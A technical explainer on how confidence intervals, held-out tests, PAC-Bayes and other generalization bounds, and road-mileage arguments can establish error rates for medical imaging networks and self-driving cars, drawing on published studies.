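Patients and regulators often want to know how well a network works for a particular group, but dividing a sample into groups quickly reduces the number of diseased cases in each. Blum and colleagues reported results for each make of X-ray machine. At a common cut-off, the network flagged 67 of 74 cancers on Siemens machines and 19 of 21 on GE machines, or 90.5% for both. Because there were fewer cancers on GE machines, the interval for GE is wider, at 69.6% to 98.8%, compared with 81.5% to 96.1% for Siemens.

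Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) found the same count in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of Transpara on 24,427 American women. The network gave an intermediate or elevated score to 19 of 21 cancers among women with earlier breast surgery, and to 151 of 164 among women with neither surgery nor biopsy clips. Ambinder and colleagues conclude that sensitivity was "preserved". Their interval for the surgery group is 71.1% to 97.3%, slightly narrower than the Swiss one for the same count because they used an approximate method. At the lower end, the network would miss 29 of every 100 cancers, compared with about 8 in the reference group. The data are too few to show that sensitivity was preserved, although they give no sign that it fell. They do show that false alarms were more common after surgery. Among women without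 cancer, 5.9% of the surgery group had an elevated score, compared with 2.7% of the reference group, and the intervals are narrow and well separated because each group included thousands of women.

Testing many groups requires dividing $\delta$ among them, as with repeated rounds of testing. With twenty groups, each Hoeffding margin widens by about 41%.

### How often researchers report an interval

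*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining structures in an image, from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a leading venue for medical image computing. Only one paper reported confidence intervals, and more than half reported no measure of variability. For 77 papers, Christodoulou and colleagues reconstructed the missing intervals from the published averages. Their median width was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the median lead of the best method over the runner-up.

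A year later, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) added 126 papers on classification. More than 80% of all the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical gain in accuracy was one percentage point. The median test set in the classification papers had 500 images, and the researchers estimate that showing a gain of one point takes at least eight times as many.

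Companies face stricter rules than researchers. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires confidence intervals in submissions for AI devices. Still, little information about the devices is public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found a reported sample size for 323 of them, with a median of 300. Even if half of 300 patients had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a confidence interval of 84% to 94%.

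### Choosing a model with the test set

The binomial bound holds only if nobody used the test cases to build or choose the network. Suppose developers train 100 networks that all have a true error rate of 3%, test each on the same 2,000 images, and keep the best. If the networks err independently, the best one will make about 42 errors by luck, instead of the expected 60. Calculating the bound as if it were the only candidate gives an upper limit of 2.7%, below its true error rate. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually smaller. In their 2025 survey, Christodoulou and colleagues name choosing a network by its test results in this way as a common source of false claims.

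Choosing a cut-off on the test data can also make performance look better than it is. Blum and colleagues used the same mammograms to pick the best cut-off for each machine and to measure its performance, so their figures for the tuned cut-offs are probably somewhat optimistic. They did resample the data to estimate how uncertain the cut-offs were.

The usual remedy is to split the data into three parts. Developers train on the first, make all their choices using the second, and use the third only once, to test the final network. They have to split the data before doing anything else, because even scaling the images with averages from the whole data set leaks information about the test cases into training.

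If developers must use the test set to choose among candidates, they can keep the guarantee valid by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For the winner above, this raises the limit from 2.7% to 3.4%. The limit rises slowly as candidates are added, because the margin depends on the logarithm of their number. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 held-out cases and $\delta = 0.1$, a bound that covers a billion models adds at most 6.94 percentage points to the measured error. Hoeffding's inequality with the same correction adds 3.4 points. However, developers have to count every model the search could have reached, not only those it visited, and that number is hard to state when they adjust each new network after seeing the last test result.

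Holding data back also has a drawback. In *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging*, Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues (2021) call the Hoeffding bound on a held-out set simple and effective, but object that the network can't learn from the held-out cases, which matters most when few patients have the disease. They add that the bound gives no insight into why a network generalizes. Bounds computed from the training data are meant to avoid both problems.

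### Repeated patients and consecutive frames

A screening examination usually produces four images, two of each breast. If something about a patient's tissue confuses the network in one image, it may well do so in the others. Counting all four as separate cases leaves the average error unchanged but makes the interval too narrow. When each patient supplies $m$ images and the errors on any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the information in $n$ images is equivalent to about

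$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With four images each from 500 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 images are worth about 800.

Video frames give a much weaker guarantee than the same number of independent images. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 10,000 frames in under six minutes. Suppose these frames show 100 pedestrians for 100 frames each, and the network detects each pedestrian either in every frame or in none. A test without errors then amounts to 100 independent successes, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3% instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 independent images would give.

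The remedy is to count patients or encounters instead of images. Ambinder and colleagues did this by including one examination per woman. Developers who want to use every image can average the loss within each patient and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the averages, with $n$ as the number of patients. They also have to keep all of a patient's images together in either the training data or the test data. For driving, even separate encounters may be too alike, since pedestrians on one drive share the weather and the light. If developers take only one case from each ten-minute drive, the three million tests for a one-in-a-million error rate require 500,000 hours of driving, or 1,000 days for fifty cars driving ten hours a day.

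### Wrong reference labels

A test counts how often the network disagrees with the reference labels, but some of those labels are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, whenever the network is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too. The true error rate is therefore at most the rate of disagreement plus the share of wrong labels. If a network agrees with all 10,000 labels in a test but 0.5% of labels in general are wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.53%, compared with 0.03% if all labels were correct. A test cannot establish an error rate of one in a million if more than one in a million labels are wrong.

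In screening, the most harmful label errors are cancers that nobody found. In the Swiss study, the network flagged 99 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had detected, a sensitivity of 86.1%. A cancer registry revealed 15 interval cancers, diagnosed within a year, of which the network had flagged only 10. Including them lowered its sensitivity to 83.8%. Measured performance also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Ambinder and colleagues' study included 18 interval cancers. The network it tested gave 10 of them an intermediate or elevated score but marked the cancer's location in only 3.

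Checking every label is expensive, so researchers often check only some. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* evaluates software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Out of 5,042 scans, radiologists reviewed the 93 that the software had flagged and a random 107 of the rest. Two radiologists read each of these scans independently, and a third settled disagreements. When calculating results for the full set, the researchers assumed that none of the unreviewed scans showed clots. Even if all 107 were clear, by the rule of three up to 2.8% of the unreviewed scans could show clots, which is more than 130 scans, compared with the 93 that the software flagged.

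Biopsies, long follow-up and independent readers reduce label error, and a random re-check can give an upper limit on what remains. Suppose experts re-label 1,000 of the pedestrian network's test images, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. Up to 0.3% of the labels could still be wrong, which raises the network's limit from 3.7% to 4.0%. Each of the two limits uses $\delta = 0.05$, so the combined limit holds with 90% confidence.

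## Guarantees computed from the training data

A developer with millions of street scenes can spare some for a held-out set, but one with only 130 mammograms that show cancer may be reluctant to set 26 aside. Many developers measure the error on held-out cases and then retrain on all the data, so the error bound they calculated applies to the network they discarded. A bound computed from the training data would let them use every case for both training and the guarantee.

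Such a bound may also help explain why a network generalizes. Sicilia and colleagues say a good bound should identify something developers can change, much like a doctor's advice to eat less salt. Developers also have a regulatory reason to compute generalization bounds, since European aviation guidance calls for them.

### One margin for every possible network

The correction for choosing among candidates, which divides $\delta$ by their number, also works for training. Training chooses among all the networks that the parameters can produce. If there are $N$ of them and $m$ training cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $N$ networks satisfies

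$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Researchers call this uniform convergence, because one margin covers all the networks at once, including whichever one training returns.

For neural networks, $N$ is very large. A network with $d$ parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32d}$ possible settings, so $\ln N$ is about $22d$. The margin falls below 1 only when there are more than 11 training cases per parameter. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has more than 10 million parameters. It would need over 110 million images for any guarantee and about 44 billion for a margin of five percentage points, whereas Sicilia and colleagues had about 9,000 images of skin lesions.

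Counting settings overstates the choice, since many settings give the same answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the variety of the answers. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the networks can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have a VC dimension of 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but they can't produce all sixteen labellings of four points, wherever the points are. A VC bound replaces $\ln N$ with the VC dimension times a logarithmic factor.

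The replacement helps little for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. They used 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A first layer of only 72 units has 56,448 weights, more than the number of training images, which is enough to make the bound vacuous.

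An extreme case shows the reason. Suppose the available networks can label $2m$ images in every possible way, and $m$ of these images are the training set. Then one of the networks is right on every training image and wrong on all the others. A uniform margin has to cover that network even if training never returns it.

### Learning random labels

A 2017 experiment gives little reason to hope that real networks have less capacity than this worst case allows. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the correct labels of standard photograph collections with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. As Dziugaite and Roy recount, the networks still reached nearly zero training error, and training took only a small factor longer. The same kind of network trained on the correct labels also reached nearly zero training error and did well on new images.

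Dziugaite and Roy repeated the experiment with a small network, labeling each digit by coin flip. After 120 passes through the data, the network got 0.7% of the training labels and 50.8% of the test labels wrong, a gap of about 50 points. A margin that depends only on the network's design and the number of images is the same for random and correct labels, so it must be at least 50 points for both. Any useful bound must therefore depend on the labels or on the particular trained network.

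Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that uniform convergence bounds can fail even when they cover only the networks that training returns. In their examples, training produced classifiers with a small test error. But for almost any training set, they could construct a second data set, equally typical of the distribution, on which the trained classifier got nearly everything wrong. Uniform convergence requires the measured and true error to be close for all such pairs of classifier and data set, so the margin in the bound is near 1 even though the classifier generalizes well. Their examples were artificial and do not rule out other kinds of bound, but they made it doubtful that a better measure of capacity would be enough to fix uniform convergence bounds.

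### Unequal shares of the error probability

Dividing $\delta$ equally treats every network as an equally likely result of training. Developers can instead give each network $f$ its own fraction $P(f)$ of $\delta$, as long as they choose the fractions before seeing the data and the fractions add up to 1. The term $\ln N$ then becomes $\ln(1/P(f))$, which is smaller for networks given a larger fraction.

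The shares can be set by description length. If a fixed code describes a network in $b$ bits, its share can be $2^{-b}$, and the term becomes $0.69b$, so networks that compress well get smaller margins. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues) connects this idea to the observation that trained networks can often be compressed a great deal. Such bounds can also help explain why a network generalizes, which a held-out test can't do. Later work found that networks trained on images with shuffled pixels compress less well and have looser bounds, and that starting from a network trained on another task tightens the bound.

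Clinical data sets permit only a very short description of the network. For 9,000 images and a margin of ten percentage points, the whole network has to fit into about 255 bits, or 32 bytes. The bound applies to the compressed network, which may make more errors than the original.

### From single networks to a PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the unequal shares to parameters that vary continuously, where any exact setting has probability zero. They use two probability distributions over networks. The prior $P$ is fixed before anyone sees the data used in the bound. The posterior $Q$ can depend on those data in any way. To classify an image, one draws a network at random from $Q$ and uses its answer. $R(Q)$ and $\hat{R}(Q)$ are the average population and empirical risks of networks drawn this way.

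The price of moving from $P$ to $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$ over networks drawn from $Q$, with probability densities in place of probabilities for continuous parameters. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks that were improbable under $P$. For error rates there is a two-outcome version, written in lower case:

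$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The proof then takes five steps:

1. For any one network fixed in advance, the measured error is probably close to the true error. More exactly, the average of $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{R}(f)\|R(f))}$ over draws of the data is at most $2\sqrt{m}$.
2. Because $P$ does not depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most $2\sqrt{m}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
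3. For any quantity and any $Q$, the average under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under $P$. This is true of every $Q$ at once, so it remains true of one that training selected.
4. Taking $m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{R}(f)\|R(f))$ as the quantity, and using the convexity of kl, gives
$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat{R}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln\sqrt{4m}}{m}$$
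5. Since kl is never less than twice the squared difference between the two rates, it follows that
$$R(Q) \le \hat{R}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln\sqrt{4m}}{2m}}$$

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. It affects the guarantee only through the KL divergence, which can be small even for a very large network.

With $m = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a KL divergence of 500 adds a margin of about 22 percentage points to the measured error, and a divergence of 5,000 adds about 71. If the data change nothing, the divergence is zero but the margin is still 2.8 points, compared with 1.7 from Hoeffding's inequality on 5,000 held-out cases. Keeping the margin to five points requires a divergence of at most 17. If $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their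 centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. A divergence of 17 then puts the centre of $Q$ 5.8 standard deviations from the centre of the prior $P$, measured over all the parameters together.

If the prior is wide, moving the parameters the same distance from its centre adds less to the bound, but $Q$ has to be wide too, so the network must still work after large random changes to its parameters. Researchers say such a network lies in a flat minimum of the training error. The bound is small if training finds a flat minimum near the centre of the prior.

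Step 5 is for convenience and loosens the bound. With a measured error of 3% and a divergence of 500, the last formula gives a bound of 25.5%, while solving the inequality in step 4 numerically gives 17.2%. Published bounds usually come from the numerical solution.

### The first useful numbers, on handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy were the first to compute PAC-Bayes bounds below 1 for networks with many more parameters than training images. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained ordinary networks, then built $Q$ around each one, adjusting the centre and spread of $Q$ to make the bound as small as possible. They centred the prior on the parameters' random initial values, chose its width from a list fixed in advance, and split $\delta$ among the entries in that list.

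The six networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters. Used as ordinary networks, they misclassified 1.3% to 1.8% of test images. With random parameters drawn from $Q$, the test error roughly doubled, to between 3.2% and 3.5%. The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, with KL divergences of 5,144 to 8,558. The largest network had seven times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its bound was only about five points higher. For the network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the margin was 135 points, so the bound was correctly vacuous.

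This was an advance on VC bounds, which were off by orders of magnitude for the same networks. Still, the bounds were about five to six times the measured error, on a task far easier than reading a mammogram. They also apply to the random network, which could give a clinic two different answers for the same image. A majority vote over many draws would remove most of this randomness, but in general the vote is only guaranteed to err at most twice as often as $Q$ does on average, which raises the bound from 16.1% to 32.2%. The ordinary network at the centre of $Q$ has no such guarantee, although it had the lowest test error.

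### A test on skin lesions

Sicilia and colleagues tried the method on medical images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's 2018 challenge. They used ResNet-18 to classify lesions, with about 9,000 labelled images for training and computing the bound. To outline lesions, they had about 2,300 labelled images and used U-Net, a common network for medical images, and a light version with 3% of its parameters. They scored outlines with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the true outline to 1 for a perfect match. PAC-Bayes bounds work for any loss between 0 and 1, so one minus the Dice coefficient can replace the error rate.

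They split the training images in half, trained a network on the first half for 30 passes, and centred the prior on that network. They then trained $Q$ from that starting point for another 90 passes on both halves and computed the bound on the second half. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the second half. The final network learned from every image, and the KL divergence includes only the changes after the first 30 passes.

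For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of the same images and applied Hoeffding's inequality to its results on the other 10%. The held-out sets had about 900 images for classification and 230 for outlining, which gave margins of roughly 4.5 and 9 percentage points. They also tested all the networks on images that neither method had used.

The two methods gave similar guarantees and similar performance on the final test, with the held-out method slightly better on both. Sicilia and colleagues still find PAC-Bayes appealing. To show how it can help explain a result, they varied the width of the prior. U-Net's performance stayed high for standard deviations up to 0.03 and dropped suddenly at 0.04, which suggests a flat minimum of about that size. ResNet-18 and the light U-Net got steadily worse as the width increased, so their minima may be less flat.

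A non-vacuous bound from 2,300 images is impressive, but the baseline was weaker than necessary, at least for classification. If a network misclassifies 135 of 900 held-out images, the exact binomial limit is about two percentage points above the measured 15%, less than half of Hoeffding's margin. The network trained on fewer images also did slightly better on the final test, so training on all the images had no visible benefit in this experiment.

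Training the prior also weakens the bound as an explanation of generalization. If training stopped after the first half of the data, $Q$ would equal $P$, the divergence would be zero, and the second half would be an ordinary held-out set. Much of the guarantee may therefore come from testing the prior on images it had not seen. The bound explains why the later training did little harm, but not why the first 30 passes produced a network that generalizes.

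### Claims for large, unmodified networks

Randomizing a network's parameters or compressing it changes the network, but developers want a guarantee for the one they will deploy. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, claim to provide such a guarantee for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The largest network has about 645 million parameters.

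One method divides the space of possible images into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. A formula turns these counts into a margin, and the claimed bound on the error is the training error plus this margin. The margin depends on how the regions are drawn. It is 36.7 percentage points with regions around random points in pixel space, 32.0 with regions based on features extracted by another trained network, and 26.5 with regions based on clusters of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One vision transformer with 304 million parameters has a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%. Its claimed bound is 40.1% with the random points and 30.0% with the ImageNet clusters.

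However, the random-label experiment contradicts the theorem. The counts depend only on the images, so the margin is the same for every network and any labels. Suppose a network memorises random labels for the ImageNet photographs. Its training error is close to zero, so the formula limits its error on new images to about 37%, but it would be wrong on 99.9% of new images with random labels. The theorem allows the limit to fail for at most 5% of draws of the data, and here it would fail for practically every draw.

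The mistake seems to be that the proof conditions on the trained network and then treats the training images in each region as fresh, independent draws. That is correct for a network fixed beforehand, but not for one trained to fit those images. Than and Phan state that their theorem allows the network to depend on the data, but the theorem cannot be true in general for such networks. Their limits are above the measured error for all 30 networks, but adding 37 points to the training error would also give a limit above the measured error for any network whose measured error exceeds its training error by less than 37 points.

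Even at face value, the method would not suit most clinical data. Than and Phan report that the bound is vacuous below roughly 10,000 cases. Three simpler classifiers erred on 2% to 3% of the test cases in a set of 100,000 news items, but the bounds were between 78% and 81%.

They also propose a measure of where a network's errors fall. Its correlation with test error across six networks was 0.99, but they calculated it from errors on the validation images, so a close match is unsurprising. When they calculated the related margin of their more general bound from training images, its correlation with test error was 0.79, the same as for the training error alone.

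### Certifying the training procedure

A different approach is to examine how much the trained network's loss on other cases would change if any single training case were replaced. If the change is always small, the network cannot have relied on memorising individual examples. Researchers call this property algorithmic stability, and the average generalization gap is never larger than a suitable measure of the change. Earlier stability bounds required mathematical properties of the loss that deep networks often lack, or used numerical estimates that could be too low.

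Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute stability with formal verification. At each training step, their software computes a range for each parameter that is wide enough to include the result of training on any data set that differs from the real one in up to $k$ cases. After training, it calculates how much the loss on a given case could vary across all the networks within those ranges.

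This describes stability near one data set, but the theorem requires an average over all the data sets that might have been drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker account for the difference by including other data sets, with less weight the more distant they are, and then multiplying by a correction factor. With their default setting and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor is about 3.9.

In tests, their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other stability bounds with a valid proof, but the certified networks were small. For photographs and tweets, the bounds covered only a small classifier on top of a large network with fixed parameters. This classifier had one layer of 16 units in most tests and learned from 500 examples to separate animals from other objects, or hate speech from other tweets. The ranges widen as networks get deeper or train for longer, and can eventually make the bound vacuous.

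Such a bound has two limitations in a safety case. First, it covers the average gap over all possible training sets, but the network in a particular car or clinic was trained on only one. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound for the actual network, but with 500 training cases it multiplies the certified change in loss by about 56. Second, the tighter version of their method uses 500 to 1,000 separate validation cases. Applied to those cases, Hoeffding's inequality would put the actual network's error rate within 5.5 percentage points of the measured rate for 500 cases, or 3.9 for 1,000.

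### Next to a held-out test

For the digit and photograph networks, one can set the published bounds beside the exact 95% limit that the test images give:

| Network | Measured error | Bound from training data | Limit from test images | What the bound requires besides i.i.d. data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 471,000 parameters | 3.4% | 16.1% | 3.7% | A prior fixed in advance; random parameters in use |
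| Digits, 2.4 million parameters | 3.5% | 22.3% | 3.8% | The same |
| Photographs, 304 million parameters | 20.3% | 40.1%, or 30.0% using validation images | 20.6% | A network not fitted to the training images, which is false here |
| Photographs, 645 million parameters | 11.8% | 42.2% | 12.0% | The same |

Researchers have compared designs on ImageNet's validation images for years, so the limits for photographs may be somewhat too low. But with 50,000 images, even correcting for a billion candidate designs would add less than two percentage points.

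When a held-out set is available, no bound computed from training data is tight enough for a safety claim. For a target of one wrong decision in a million, a held-out test requires three million error-free cases, while a PAC-Bayes bound requires nearly 12 million error-free training cases even if the divergence is zero. Each unit of divergence adds a million cases. At the lowest divergence that Dziugaite and Roy obtained, the total would be about 5.2 billion cases.

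The comparison is closer when diseased cases are scarce. Suppose a developer has 130 cancers and wants an upper limit on the share that the network misses. Holding back 26 of them gives a Hoeffding margin of 24 points. A PAC-Bayes bound on all 130 has a smaller margin if the divergence is below about 9. That is very small for a network trained from random parameters, but more plausible for one pretrained on another hospital's mammograms. The prior may depend on any data outside the 130 cases, so the divergence then reflects only the local training. The limit would still be more than 20 points above the measured miss rate unless local training hardly changed the network.

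## Rare crashes and the miles needed to measure them

The bounds so far limit how often a network gives wrong answers. How often a car crashes also depends on its brakes, its backup systems and other people's reactions. Counting crashes per mile measures the combined result directly, but deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before the number of deaths is informative.

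### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated this distance. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a self-driving car has the same chance of a death in every mile, $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, and that each mile is independent of the others. It then drives $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-F)^n$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $F$, this probability has to be 5%:

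$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

This calculation applies the rule of three to miles instead of test cases. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

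The number of miles needed depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. Reaching that level would take 64 million miles, while 99% would take 422 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

Computer scientists described this problem in 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone could not establish the reliability demanded of life-critical software. Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same calculation, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

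### Why "20% better" takes 5 or 11 billion miles

A test that permits no deaths gives the shortest distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate a rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
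| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For deaths, the report also gives a figure of about 5 billion miles for the last claim. Both figures come from the same formula. If $H$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's true rate, the distance is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + z}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

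where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and $z$ to the chance that a fleet that really is 20% safer passes the test. With $z = 0$ the chance is 50% and the distance is 5 billion miles. With $z = 0.842$ the chance is 80% and the distance is 11 billion.

Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. The fleet passes only if it has 43 deaths or fewer, and since its actual count varies around that average, it fails about half the time. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the fleet 99, and the fleet passes with up to about 107.

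Smaller improvements take many more miles to prove, with 215 billion needed to show that a fleet is 5% safer. These figures also assume a known, fixed death rate for human drivers, although that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If it takes decades to show that a fleet beats the 2013 rate, human drivers may by then be safer than the fleet.

### Starting from a prior belief

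Engineers usually have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road, and the calculation above ignores it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, account for it with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, meaning a probability assigned to every possible failure rate before the test. When the test produces few failures or none, the choice of prior can determine the result. Their method therefore needs only a partial statement, for example 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

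For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior allows only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$ the car meets the engineers' goal, a rate of $\epsilon$, and otherwise its rate is just above $p$, the rate they need to rule out. After $n$ miles the odds that the car is the good one are

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human rate and $\epsilon$ to a hundredth of it. If $\theta$ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance. If $\theta$ is 0.1, they start at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million miles.

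Most of the confidence in the shorter test comes from the prior. At $\theta = 0.95$ the odds start at 19 to 1, so the formula gives a required distance of zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a prior could come from simple backup systems without learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. But 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a strong belief to hold before any road test, and a regulator may not share it.

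The method also requires far more driving than the classical calculation if somebody dies. With one death and $\theta = 0.9$, their formula gives about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million. Their example assumes only that the true rate is above $10^{-15}$ per mile. The least favourable prior then assigns the good car that rate, which makes a death almost impossible, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not the good one.

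### Two sensing systems that fail separately

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a way to test for sensing errors with fewer miles. In its simplest form, the car has two separate sensing systems, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, and makes a dangerous mistake only if both fail at once. If they fail independently, the probability of a joint failure is the product of their individual probabilities. To keep joint failures at the human death rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, each system can fail about once every 9,600 miles. Testing for that rate takes about 29,000 failure-free miles per system.

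As with the network and its emergency brake, the saving depends on the two systems failing independently. If one system fails in 1% of the miles in which the other does, joint failures are about 96 times as frequent as they would be under independence. To check for this, developers could collect failures of the first system and see how often the second fails too. They would need about 29,000 failures of the first system, with the second failing in none of them. Since the first system fails once per 9,600 miles, collecting that many would take 275 million miles.

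The redundancy argument thus replaces the long test with an assumption that takes an equally long test to confirm. It still has a practical advantage, because human-driven cars that carry the sensors can record the miles without endangering anyone. But redundancy covers only sensing, so it does not help if both systems detect a cyclist correctly and the planning software then steers the car into her path.

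### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner. Using them as evidence about deaths assumes that the car's injury crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' injury crashes. A car that had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would still kill as many people if its remaining injury crashes were five times as deadly. That could happen if the car avoided most low-speed collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian and did not brake. Crashes with serious injuries are a better proxy because they resemble fatal ones more closely, but they are rarer.

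Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, are even more common. Zhao and colleagues warn that calling a fall in disengagements an improvement in safety is misleading and possibly dangerous. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more, pay less attention, and sometimes fail to take over when they should. A company can also lower the figure by encouraging its drivers to intervene less.

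### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Developers can also simulate traffic in which dangerous events are more common than on real roads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a version from the University of Michigan. They first build a simulation that reproduces ordinary traffic, then make the other road users more likely to do things that threaten the car under test. A statistical technique called importance sampling corrects for the change. If $P$ is the distribution of ordinary traffic and $Q$ the more dangerous one, the crash rate in ordinary traffic is

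$$\Pr{}_P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\mathbb{1}(\text{crash in } x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the car crashes in situation $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously once in a million miles on the road and once in 100 miles in the simulation. Each crash that results counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, and the test finds them 10,000 times as fast.

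This works only if the simulated traffic and car behave like the real ones, and if $Q$ includes everything that can make the car crash. If a harmless-looking event confuses the car and the simulation doesn't make that event more common, the test will not find the fault any faster. If the simulation leaves the event out, as it might leave out 7,000 dark traffic signals, the test will never find the fault.

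In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan police data. This close match is good evidence that the simulation reproduces how people crash into each other, but people may drive differently around a robotaxi.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports the group's results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. One part of the assessment resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, each in several dozen situations. The car passes a skill only if it avoids collisions in every situation, with three attempts at each. Autoware passed 6 of the 14, including following another car and responding to one that cuts in. It collided in 79% of the tests in which a pedestrian or other unprotected road user crossed away from a crosswalk,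 and in 71% of those in which an oncoming car was partly in its lane.

Passing the test is limited evidence that a car is safe. The car avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in situations, but a car that fails in 8% of such situations would do the same about one time in twenty.

The other part used the more dangerous traffic to estimate a crash rate of $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware also sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts during the test, a fault its developers then fixed. The simulation covered only daytime driving in fair weather on roads with a 30 mph limit.

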